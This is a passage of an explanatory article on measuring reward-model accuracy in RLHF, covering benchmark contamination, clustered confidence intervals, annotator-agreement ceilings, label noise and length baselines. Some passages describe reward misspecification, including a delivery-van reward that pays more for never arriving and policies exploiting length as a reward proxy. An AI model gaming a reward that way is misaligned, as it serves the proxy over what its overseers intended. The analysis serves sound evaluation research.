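The models kept 19.6 points of their 22.4-point advantage over guessing, or about 88%, so most of what they had learned applied to other labellers too. The 2.8-point drop is larger than the stated uncertainty would readily explain, which suggests that a modest part of the accuracy came from the habits of individual labellers. The true drop could be somewhat larger, because the researchers don't mention keeping prompts apart in this experiment, and the models may have trained on some of the held-out group's prompts, with rankings from other people.

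The appendix describes the held-out labellers as "drawn from the same set as the training labelers", which limits the result a good deal. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers about which outputs were better, with 75% agreement as a rough cutoff. It then gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat. Three-quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. The reward models had not been trained on the held-out labellers' judgements, but these labellers had passed the same screening and learned the task the same way as the others.

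The result therefore supports a prediction about the next contractor OpenAI might have hired through this process, but it is much weaker evidence about the customers who wrote the prompts or about the public. OpenAI also hired a second group of labellers without screening them, but they compared the outputs of finished chatbots, which tested the policies rather than the accuracy of the reward models.

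### Duplicates and contaminated benchmarks

Contamination means that the training data contains test material. It can happen within one dataset, when the same prompt appears twice and one copy goes into the training set and the other into the test set. It can also happen between datasets, when developers train on a public collection that contains prompts from a public benchmark.

Developers usually look for overlap by searching the two sets for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word pieces. Lambert describes another method, which is to search for shared strings of a fixed length, such as 50 characters. The developers of the language model Tülu 3 searched for shared 8-grams and found overlaps in several popular datasets. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, shared prompts with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. WildChat, a collection of real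 chatbot conversations, shared prompts with safety tests.

Searching for short n-grams flags stock phrases such as "I want you to act as a", while searching for long ones misses prompts in which someone has changed a few words. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removed exact matches, as well as prompts that shared both n-grams and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a name, with a test prompt. This removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. No search of this kind reliably finds a paraphrase. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, adds that a multiple-choice question can escape detection if its options are in a different order or start with "a." instead of "A)".

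The best-documented case of a reward model's training data overlapping with a benchmark involves RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) combined public datasets into a training set of about 82,000 pairs. Another reward model had labelled nearly three-quarters of these pairs, and people had labelled only a minority. A model trained on the set reached the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Lambert (natolambert on GitHub) then searched the training data for runs of 7 to 13 words shared with RewardBench prompts. He listed 673 matches, 530 of them in the mathematics and coding subsets, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

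The benchmark prompts seem to have entered the dataset by accident. Lambert traced them to a part of the dataset called Magpie Ultra, whose makers gave the language model Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and let it write both the user's requests and the answers. He thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the same prompts, which would explain why it reproduced them. The search compared only prompts, so a reward model trained on this data had seen some of the benchmark's prompts but may not have seen the pairs of responses it would have to rank.

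When Liu and colleagues removed the overlapping pairs and retrained their models, the RewardBench scores rose. The overlap may still have given the models an advantage, because removing the pairs changed more than the overlap. According to *RM-R1* (2025), the chosen responses in Magpie Ultra were typically single-turn and the rejected ones multi-turn, a pattern that a reward model could learn in place of quality. *RM-R1* discarded this part of the dataset entirely. Removing some of it may have helped the Skywork models by weakening this misleading cue, and the gain could have outweighed any loss from the missing benchmark prompts. A better test would compare removing the overlapping pairs with removing the same number of other pairs from Magpie Ultra.

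When developers don't release their training data, outsiders can't search it for overlap and have to look for indirect signs. Wang looked for such signs in a later series of Skywork models in July 2025, using 154 questions from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is objectively correct. The prompts told the chatbot to finish by writing its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters but kept the answer itself. A reward model that judged the substance should have scored about the same as before.

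The flagship model fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, a drop of 13.6 points, while four related models fell by between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The flagship had led its closest relative, which had trained on 14 million fewer pairs, by 5.8 points before the change and trailed it by 3.2 points afterwards. Wang takes this as evidence that the flagship had overfitted to the benchmark's format, and as a possible but unproven sign of contamination. That level of confidence seems right, because the drops amount to 21 questions for the flagship and 7 to 9 for the others, and a model could also have learned the format from similar prompts that weren't in JudgeBench.

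Contamination in one popular dataset can affect many models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. If such models all do well on a benchmark, their agreement adds little evidence. Lambert flagged models on the leaderboard with a warning if they were known to have trained on the contaminated set. *RewardBench 2* uses new prompts instead. Xue and colleagues built their test set from private search traffic, so its labels had never been public.

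### How many pairs a test set is worth

A clean test set still gives only an estimate. For a model that orders 70% of 3,600 independent pairs correctly, the standard error, calculated as for the checkpoints above, is 0.76 points. The margin for a 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times the standard error, or ±1.5 points. (An interval calculated this way contains the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated samples.)

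Now suppose the 3,600 pairs come from 100 prompts with nine responses each. The pairs from one prompt aren't independent. If the prompt is about tax law and the model can't recognise a correct answer, it will probably get many of the 36 pairs wrong. The design effect is the factor by which this kind of clustering increases the variance of the score. For clusters of equal size,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

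where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the average correlation between the results on two pairs from the same prompt.

The design effect formula comes from adding up variances. Each pair counts as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and v is the variance of one such result. The total for a prompt's m pairs has variance m × v from the individual pairs, plus m × (m − 1) × ρ × v from the correlations among them. If the pairs were independent, the variance would be only m × v, so dividing the total variance by m × v gives the design effect.

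With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 35 × 0.2 = 8. The 3,600 pairs therefore give only as much precision as 3,600 / 8 = 450 independent pairs, and the margin grows from ±1.5 to ±4.2 points. A correlation of 0.2 is plausible because many pairs from the same prompt also share a response. Each of a prompt's 36 pairs shares a response with 14 of the other 35. If the correlation were 0.5 between pairs that share a response and zero between the rest, the average would be 0.2.

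The same number of pairs is worth more when it is spread over more prompts:

| Test set | Pairs | Design effect if ρ = 0.2 | Equivalent independent pairs | 95% margin at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 9 responses each | 3,600 | 8 | 450 | ±4.2 points |
| 600 prompts, 4 responses each | 3,600 | 2 | 1,800 | ±2.1 points |
| 3,600 prompts, 2 responses each | 3,600 | 1 | 3,600 | ±1.5 points |

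Ranking more responses to the same 100 prompts soon adds little precision, because at this correlation a prompt can never count for more than 1 / 0.2 = 5 independent pairs.

Developers usually don't know ρ, but they can use a clustered bootstrap to avoid estimating it. They draw prompts at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original test set, keep all the pairs from each prompt drawn, and recompute the accuracy. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Xue and colleagues did this for their 10,511 pairs, which came from 2,991 queries. For a simple word-matching method that scored 56.2%, the interval ran from 54.9% to 57.4%. Treating the pairs as independent would have given a margin of about 0.95 points instead of 1.25, so the design effect was roughly 1.7. It was much smaller than 8 partly because each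 query had only 3.5 pairs on average.

Test pairs can be clustered by annotator as well as by prompt. If ten annotators labelled 360 test pairs each, a correlation of only 0.01 between results for the same annotator would give a design effect of 4.6. Developers should resample whatever they want to generalise over. An interval based on resampling prompts describes how the score might change with other prompts, but it treats the annotators as fixed. To estimate how the score might change with other annotators, developers have to resample annotators, and they need enough of them for the interval to be informative.

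Sometimes the pairs don't fall into separate clusters. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested reward models for simulated robots and found that some models scored well but still produced poor behaviour. Their test set consisted of all 1,770 possible pairs (60 × 59 / 2) of 60 trajectories, or recorded runs of a robot. Their largest training set likewise consisted of all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 trajectories. The researchers kept the training and test trajectories separate, which prevented the leak that a random split of pairs would have caused.

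Each test trajectory appears in 59 pairs, or 3.3% of the test set. Badly misjudging one trajectory could therefore lower a model's score by up to 3.3 points, more than the total error of a model that scores 97%. At an accuracy of 95%, 1,770 independent pairs would give a margin of error of ±1.0 point. But the pairs are not independent, because each shares a trajectory with 116 others. If results for such pairs had a correlation of just 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 116 × 0.05 = 6.8 and the margin about ±2.6 points.

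The bootstrap for this test set should resample the 60 trajectories. Each repetition draws 60 trajectories with replacement, forms all the pairs among them, leaves out any pair of a trajectory with itself, and recomputes the accuracy. Resampling the 1,770 pairs directly would treat them as independent.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Developers often care less about a model's exact accuracy than about whether it beats another model. If both models were scored on the same pairs, comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. Some pairs are easy for both models and some are hard for both, and only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to tell the models apart.

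Suppose model A scores 72% and model B scores 70% on the same 2,000 independent pairs. Each score has a 95% margin of error of about ±2 points, so the intervals overlap. If the models order 200 of the pairs differently, with A right on 120 and B on 80, the difference in accuracy is (120 − 80) / 2,000, or 2 points. Its standard error is about √(120 + 80) / 2,000, or 0.7 points, so the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 3.4 points in A's favour. If the models disagreed on 600 pairs, split 320 to 280, the difference would still be 2 points, but the interval would run from about −0.4 to 4.4, and B could be the better model.

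McNemar's test applies this reasoning by calculating how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if the two models were equally likely to be right when they disagree. The probability is about 0.006 for the split of 120 to 80 and about 0.11 for the split of 320 to 280.

In the earlier comparison by Singhal and colleagues, one training method scored 62.5% and another 61.5% on about 1,600 pairs, a net difference of 16 pairs. That difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two models had ordered fewer than about 67 pairs (4% of the test set) differently. Two separately trained reward models would probably disagree more often than that.

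McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so clustering can make a difference look more significant than it is. Resampling whole prompts corrects for this too, with the difference between the two models' accuracies recorded in each repetition. Xue and colleagues used both methods and also corrected for making several comparisons. With product descriptions written as prose, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.5% and a competitor, Jina-m0, scored 78.1%. The two models' separate intervals overlapped, but the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.003 under McNemar's test and 0.009 after allowing for clustering. The design effects in these comparisons were between 1.2 and 1.4, and allowing for clustering changed none of the conclusions.

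In another comparison, Xue and colleagues' smallest model scored 0.9 points below an untuned model about seven times its size, with an interval from 1.9 points below to 0.2 above. They report detecting no difference but do not call the models equal. Given the interval, the small model could still be almost two points worse. To show that two models are equivalent, a developer would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then use enough test prompts to rule out anything larger.

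## Annotator agreement and the highest accuracy a model can reach

A test label usually records one person's choice, and someone else might have chosen differently. If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, a model that always picks A will match a randomly chosen annotator's label 70% of the time. No model that sees only the prompt and the two responses can do better on that pair. The highest accuracy a model can expect on a whole test set is the average, over all pairs, of the share of annotators who choose the more popular response. A score of 70% is close to that limit if most pairs divide people about 70 to 30, but far below it if nearly everyone agrees on nearly every pair.

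Developers rarely know the shares, because most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label. But they often have a smaller set of pairs that two or more people labelled, from which they can calculate an agreement rate.

### How often annotators agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), labellers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. In the training data, two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time. On a subset of pairs where the same model wrote both summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

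For chat, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 73% among InstructGPT's labellers. InstructGPT's reward models matched their training labellers 72.4% of the time. That is about as often as two labellers matched each other, though it looks mediocre next to 100%.

How ties are counted can change what an agreement rate means. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of trained experts and a group of outside annotators compared the same 209 pairs of chatbot responses, choosing the better response or calling a tie. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other didn't. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, and excluding ties here too would probably have raised the 70% considerably.

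Agreement on images varies more. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare AI-generated posters, logos and other graphic designs. Their rank correlations imply that two designers ordered a pair the same way about 57.6% of the time. The rate was 55% for colour harmony and 61% for whether the text in the image matched the brief. The same calculation gives about 65% for an older dataset of photo-like images. *UrbanAlign* (2026) reports 78% to 87% agreement on questions such as which of two streets looks safer or more boring, but these figures compare the majority votes of two groups, and a group's majority varies less than one person's choice.

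### From agreement to a ceiling

An agreement rate does not give the ceiling directly, but it does limit where the ceiling can be. Take a pair on which a share q of annotators chooses the more popular option, and let d be that option's lead, q − (1 − q). A pair that divides people 70 to 30 has a lead of 0.4. A model that always picks the more popular option matches a random annotator with probability q, which equals (1 + d)/2. Two random annotators agree if both choose the popular option or both choose the other one, which happens with probability

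q² + (1 − q)² = (1 + d²)/2

Averaging over all the pairs gives the agreement rate A and the ceiling C:

A = (1 + average of d²)/2

C = (1 + average of d)/2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than d², so the ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate. And because an average never exceeds the square root of the average square, the average lead is at most √(2A − 1). Together these give

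A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

For A = 0.73, the square root is 0.678 and the ceiling lies between 73% and 84%.

The ceiling is 73% if everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and people divide evenly on the other 54%, because a perfect predictor gets all of the unanimous pairs right and half of the rest. The ceiling is 84% if about 84% of people choose the popular option on every pair. Real datasets fall in between. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, assumes that an annotator is equally likely to be wrong on every item. Its formula covers any number of labels, and with two labels it gives the 84% ceiling.

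A third label per pair doesn't help to locate the ceiling within this range. With two options, the probability that three annotators all agree is (3A − 1)/2 however the leads are distributed, so it adds no information beyond A. To narrow the range, developers need at least four labels on some pairs.

The same limits follow from a result about the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data, the copied label is like a second annotator's label for the same case, so the rule is wrong as often as two annotators disagree. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved that with two labels the rule's error rate lies between e and 2e(1 − e), where e is the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve. Replacing the rule's error rate with 1 − A and e with 1 − C gives the limits on the ceiling.

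| What people compared | Agreement between two people | Range for the ceiling against one person's label |
|---|---|---|
| Chat responses (InstructGPT) | 73% | 73–84% |
| Summaries from a model trained on written examples | 68.6% | 69–80% |
| Photo-like images | 65% | 65–77% |
| Summaries from a policy trained on reward-model scores | 60.4% | 60–73% |
| Graphic designs | 57.6% | 58–69% |

An accuracy of 70% against single designers' labels would be implausibly high for the graphic designs, but on the chat data it could be up to 14 points below the highest accuracy a model can reach.

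The two rows for summaries come from Stiennon and colleagues, who used the same reward model for both. It matched labellers 70.8% of the time on summaries from the model trained on examples and 62.3% of the time on summaries from the trained policy. Agreement between labellers fell by about as much, although the 60.4% figure has a standard error of 5.9 points. The reward model's lower score is therefore probably due more to harder pairs than to a worse model.

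### Why beating human agreement is not superhuman

Researchers have often treated annotator agreement as the limit on a model's accuracy. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Simulations by Richie and colleagues (2022) later showed that it is not an upper bound, as Inoshita (2026) notes in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*. The derivation above explains why. The ceiling equals the agreement rate only when annotators are either unanimous or evenly divided on every pair.

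Stiennon and colleagues' reward model matched a labeller's choice 70.8% of the time, while another labeller matched it 68.6% of the time. The model could predict labels better than one person does without judging summaries better, because each labeller's choices include lapses and personal tastes that hardly help to predict what someone else will choose. A model trained on many people's choices can learn the popular option and ignore most of these lapses and tastes. A vote among people has the same advantage, and the majority of at least three other labellers matched a labeller 74.4% of the time. So even at predicting labels, the model probably did less well than a small group of people.

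Scoring a model against the majority grade instead of each person's grades can also make it look superhuman. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images, and two of them gave the same grade 57.6% of the time on average. An automatic judge matched their majority grade 67.9% of the time. But its chance-corrected agreement with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, while the people averaged 0.53 with each other. The judge agreed with individuals about as well as one more person would, and it scored higher against the majority because the majority grade was easier to match.

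*UrbanAlign* makes the opposite mistake of treating the agreement rate as the ceiling. Its model picked the safer-looking street in 81.8% of pairs, and two groups of voters agreed on 81.6%, so the paper suggests that the question is "fully solved within the noise margin". But at that agreement rate, a model might be able to match one group's majority vote in up to 90% of pairs.

### Five designers per pair

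*TASTE* has enough votes per pair to test these ideas. For each prompt, five designers ranked images from four image generators, which gives five votes on each of six pairs. There were 80 prompts for each of nine criteria, so there are 4,320 pairs in total. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of them, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues trained a small network to predict the designers' choices, and its best version reached an accuracy of 0.611. They compared this with what they call a single-rater ceiling, the average share of designers who voted with the majority:

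0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741

On this comparison the model is 13 points worse than a typical designer. But the 0.741 figure includes each designer's own vote in the majority that designer is supposed to predict. A majority of five people is at least three, so the measure can't fall below 0.6. Five designers who chose by coin toss would score 0.6875 on average. (The paper gives 0.625, but that is the probability of a 3–2 split.) Most of the gap between 0.741 and 0.5 would therefore exist even if the designers had no tastes in common.

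A fairer test compares each designer with the other four. When all five agree, each designer matches the others. In a 4–1 split, the four designers in the majority each face a 3–1 vote in their favour and the fifth faces a 4–0 vote against, so 80% match. In a 3–2 split, each of the three in the majority faces a 2–2 tie, which counts as half, and each of the other two faces a 3–1 vote against. That gives 30%, and the average becomes

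0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.602

Designers who chose at random would score 0.5 on this measure, as they should. The model's 0.611 now looks about as good as a designer's score. However, a majority of four is a noisier target than the majority of five the model had to predict, because four votes can tie.

The vote shares can also be used to estimate how accurately a sixth designer would predict the majority vote of the original five. If designers vote independently and come from the same pool, the shares give averages of 0.152 for d² and 0.050 for d⁴. These two averages are almost enough to calculate the estimate.

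| Votes of the five designers | Published single-rater ceiling | Estimate for a sixth designer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 73% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 64% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 56% | 60.2% |
| All pairs | 74.1% | 62% | 61.1% |

Five designers with weak preferences are sometimes unanimous by luck, which helps explain why the estimate for unanimous pairs is only 73%. If designers voted by coin toss, 6.25% of pairs would still get 5–0 votes, more than a third of the observed share. The model does worse than a sixth designer would on unanimous pairs and better on close ones. Its 61.1% accuracy is probably slightly inflated, because it is the best validation result among several versions and the others scored between 58% and 59%.

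The model could be about as accurate as one designer and still have a lot of room to improve. With an agreement rate of 57.6%, the highest accuracy a model can reach against a single designer's label is between 58% and 69%. If the popular option had the same lead in every pair, 16.5% of the five-person votes would be unanimous and 44.9% would split 3–2. If every pair were either settled or evenly divided, the figures would be 20.5% and 53.0%. The observed 17.3% and 46.6% are closer to the case of equal leads, so the ceiling is probably in the upper part of the range. The ceiling against the majority of five would be higher still, since with equal leads the popular option would win 83% of such votes.

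Inoshita avoids counting votes twice by dividing each item's annotators into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and scoring models against the other. Even so, on a dataset of emotions in text with about 3.4 annotators per item, estimates of the lowest possible error with seven emotion categories ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method. The only claim about a representative classifier that held under all the methods was that at least a third of its errors were unavoidable.

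### Random error, lasting differences and shared errors

People can disagree because they make random errors or because they want different things, and an agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose 75% of choices go to the popular option in every pair. This could happen because each person would choose it 75% of the time if asked repeatedly, or because 75% of people would always choose it and the other 25% never would. In both cases, two people agree 62.5% of the time and the ceiling on accuracy is 75%.

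Asking the same people again distinguishes random error from lasting differences between annotators. If disagreement is purely random error, a person repeats their choice 62.5% of the time, and if it is purely lasting differences, they always repeat it. With lasting differences, a model that is told who the annotator is could reach 100% accuracy, well above the ceiling for models that see only the responses. Knowing the annotator doesn't help to predict random errors. Collecting more labels per pair averages out random errors, but where differences are lasting, a majority label omits the minority's preferences.

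*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* found that in 16 of 17 datasets of short messages, annotators agreed with their own earlier labels more than with other annotators, which is evidence of lasting differences between them. The remaining dataset contained many low-quality labels. In *TASTE*, one designer in each panel of five disagreed with the others on most criteria, so some of that disagreement was probably lasting too.

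Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues argue that the designers don't split into larger factions with opposing tastes. Majority preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) in only 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. This makes some kinds of factions unlikely, but it can't exclude a minority whose taste is the reverse of the majority's. If three designers share one ranking and two have the opposite one, the majority preferences follow the three designers' ranking and never form a cycle.

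A ceiling also applies only to the people whose labels produced it. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimated a ceiling for ratings of street photographs and describes it as a limit on agreement with the people who gave those ratings, not with "some idealised universal perceiver".

Errors that annotators share are harder to detect because they raise agreement. Suppose 90% of annotators miss a factual mistake and prefer the response that contains it. Two annotators then agree 82% of the time, which makes the data look good. The highest accuracy a model can reach is 90%, and a model that ranks the response without the mistake higher scores 10%. Repeating the question or adding annotators from the same pool doesn't help reveal the error.

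Finding errors that labellers share requires checking their labels against a different standard. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project whose labellers liked summaries copied from the source and had low agreement with the researchers. The labellers rated the resulting summaries as good, but the researchers found them fairly poor. In their own project, they gave labellers detailed instructions, showed them the researchers' choices with explanations, and kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough. This makes the labels a better record of the researchers' judgment, which may not match what readers want. The researchers' agreement with each other rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can reveal an overlooked detail, but it can also lead people to adopt one another's opinions.

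### What happens when labels are flipped

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of random error by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in randomly chosen pairs from four public preference datasets. They then trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on the data. They report that performance was unaffected until they had swapped the responses in 30% to 40% of the pairs.

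Their own figures are less reassuring, because with 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and the dataset. A model that starts at 70% would therefore fall to between about 55% and 66.5%, and the lower figure is only about 5 points above guessing. Still, many of the models lost surprisingly little accuracy considering how many labels were wrong.

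Random flips shrink the popular option's lead without reversing it. If a share p of labels is flipped, a lead of d becomes (1 − 2p) × d. With 30% flipped, for example, a 75 to 25 split becomes 60 to 40. A model with enough data can therefore learn the same order, though it takes about six times as many labels to detect a lead that is 0.4 times as large. The model should also become less confident, and Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities did move towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels.

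Stiennon and colleagues found something similar with natural disagreement. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but leaving them out still made the reward model less accurate.

Noise therefore has different effects in the training set and the test set. In the training set, random errors mostly increase the amount of data a model needs, so a good score doesn't show that the training labels were clean. In the test set, they lower the score however good the model is. If a model picks the right option with probability t and a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, the expected score is

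t × (1 − e) + (1 − t) × e

If 30% of test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 70%. A model can therefore be more reliable than the labels it learned from without its score showing it. *TripScore* corrected for such label errors in evaluating a model that agreed with annotators 60.3% of the time on three-way labels, and estimated its true accuracy at 68.9%.

None of this applies to errors that annotators share. Random label flips affect all kinds of pairs equally, but if annotators usually prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more data will only teach the model that preference more precisely.

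### Whether a choice reveals what someone wants

Even a label without errors may not mean what the training method assumes. When researchers train a reward model on clips of behaviour, they usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond instead to regret, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable results, the definition is

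regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a position onwards. Both models use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between two clips into a probability.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and loses one point per step. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in the other it moves two steps further away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. Leaving aside the reward for arriving, which cancels out, the starting position has a value of −5, and the end positions have values of −3 and −7. The regret is 0 for the clip that approaches the destination and 4 for the other, so the regret model predicts a 0.98 probability that the first clip is preferred.

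Knox and colleagues compared the models on real choices in a similar delivery game. They taught people the rewards as sums of money, including 50 dollars for arriving and a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Because the rewards were known, they only had to fit a scaling factor to calculate each model's predictions. The average log loss on held-out choices was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

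So regret described the choices better, but neither model described them well. A loss of 0.57 means the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for a loss of 0.62. Some of the remaining loss is probably random error, and some may come from people who couldn't work out the best route.

A wrong model of choice can do more harm than you would expect from the difference in loss. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the partial-return model's predictions for clips of equal length. But adding 2 turns a penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1, and the van then gets more reward by never arriving. Two reward functions can therefore predict every choice between such clips equally well and lead to opposite behaviour. The regret model distinguishes them, because the change alters which decisions are best. This problem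 matters less for chatbots at present, since most of their training data compares single responses, where the difference between the two models largely disappears.

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of game and kept the rewards fixed. In one experiment they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. In another they taught people to calculate one of the two and choose by it. Both methods moved choices significantly towards whichever preference model the researchers intended. Rewording the question also worked, but only for some models in some settings. When people who had learned a rule in one game then judged clips from another, only the training for partial return still had an effect.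 The researchers suspect that the regret rule, which is harder, had tired people out.

The participants in these experiments had learned the same rewards, but their labels differed because of the interface or the training. A reward model trained and tested on either group's labels could score well, even though the groups would sometimes prefer different clips. Teaching annotators a rule can raise held-out accuracy by making their choices more predictable, without bringing the model closer to what they would have wanted on their own.

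Annotators may sometimes have no settled preference to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but expect less stability on questions of harm, politics or appropriateness. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of annotators would change some verdicts, because close majorities flip easily. But average ratings also moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, which is harder to explain by chance.

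The simplest check of whether people's preferences are consistent is to repeat a comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to their own past questions to ChatGPT, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A repeat judgment of "about the same" counted as a change, so outright reversals were rarer than these figures suggest. With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

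The paper's own reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people it hadn't trained on. People repeated such choices themselves 73.9% of the time, but the highest accuracy a model can reach can be above this repeat rate, for the same reason that it can be above the rate of agreement between people. With this repeat rate, it could be as high as 85%.

A high repeat rate doesn't show what an annotator means by a label either. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean "informative", while another consistently rewards emotional support. Both have real preferences, but a dataset that records only their choices doesn't distinguish between their criteria.

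## Baselines and ablations: which features the accuracy comes from

To find out which features a reward model's accuracy comes from, researchers compare the model with a baseline, a simple rule such as "pick the longer answer". They also run ablations, in which they remove or change one part of the data, the input or the model and see how the result changes.

One reward model picked the answer people preferred 61.5% of the time on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to questions. Guessing would get 50%, and always picking the longer answer gets 55.7%, so a rule that uses only length achieves about half of the model's improvement over guessing.

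### The length experiments of 2023

Both WebGPT figures come from Singhal and colleagues, who trained reward models on the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD datasets. Only WebGPT has direct human labels. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, and the label indicates which one it wrote under a prompt designed to produce a worse response.

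The researchers then balanced the training data by length. They grouped the pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, in bins of 10 tokens. In each bin, they dropped pairs until the longer response was chosen as often as the shorter one. After balancing, a difference in length no longer predicts the choice.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
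| Reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward model trained on balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation between length and score, standard model | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing left the model only 2.6 points above guessing, or about two standard errors. Balancing also shrinks the training set, by at least 11% on WebGPT, so length may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. On Stack, the model still beat guessing by 12 points after the correlation with length disappeared, so it must have also learned something besides length. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed, which suggests the model was using features that tend to correlate with length.

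Another change to the data reduced the correlation between the model's scores and response length without lowering accuracy. The researchers added pairs in which a rejected response was labeled as better than a response to a different prompt. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy was 62.5%, 72.6% and 80%. On RLCD, the two training methods gave the same held-out accuracy, although one model's scores followed length much more closely.

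Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with length as the only reward:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length-only reward is highest when a response has its target length, which is between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. Simulated judges preferred policies trained on this reward to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For policies trained on the learned rewards, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. With 500 test prompts per dataset, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so these results show no clear benefit from anything the reward models had learned beyond length.

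The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but they can't have judged by length alone. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model for WebGPT and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, although these responses were longer on average than the length-trained policy's (141 tokens against 118). The researchers suspect that a penalty for drifting from the starting model helped the length-trained policy add useful detail instead of repetition. Without that penalty, its win rate on WebGPT was 53%.

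To see how much of the rise in learned reward during training came from something other than length, the researchers compared responses of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the increase remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. In most of the reward models' confident mistakes, the model likewise gave the higher score to a longer response that people had rejected.

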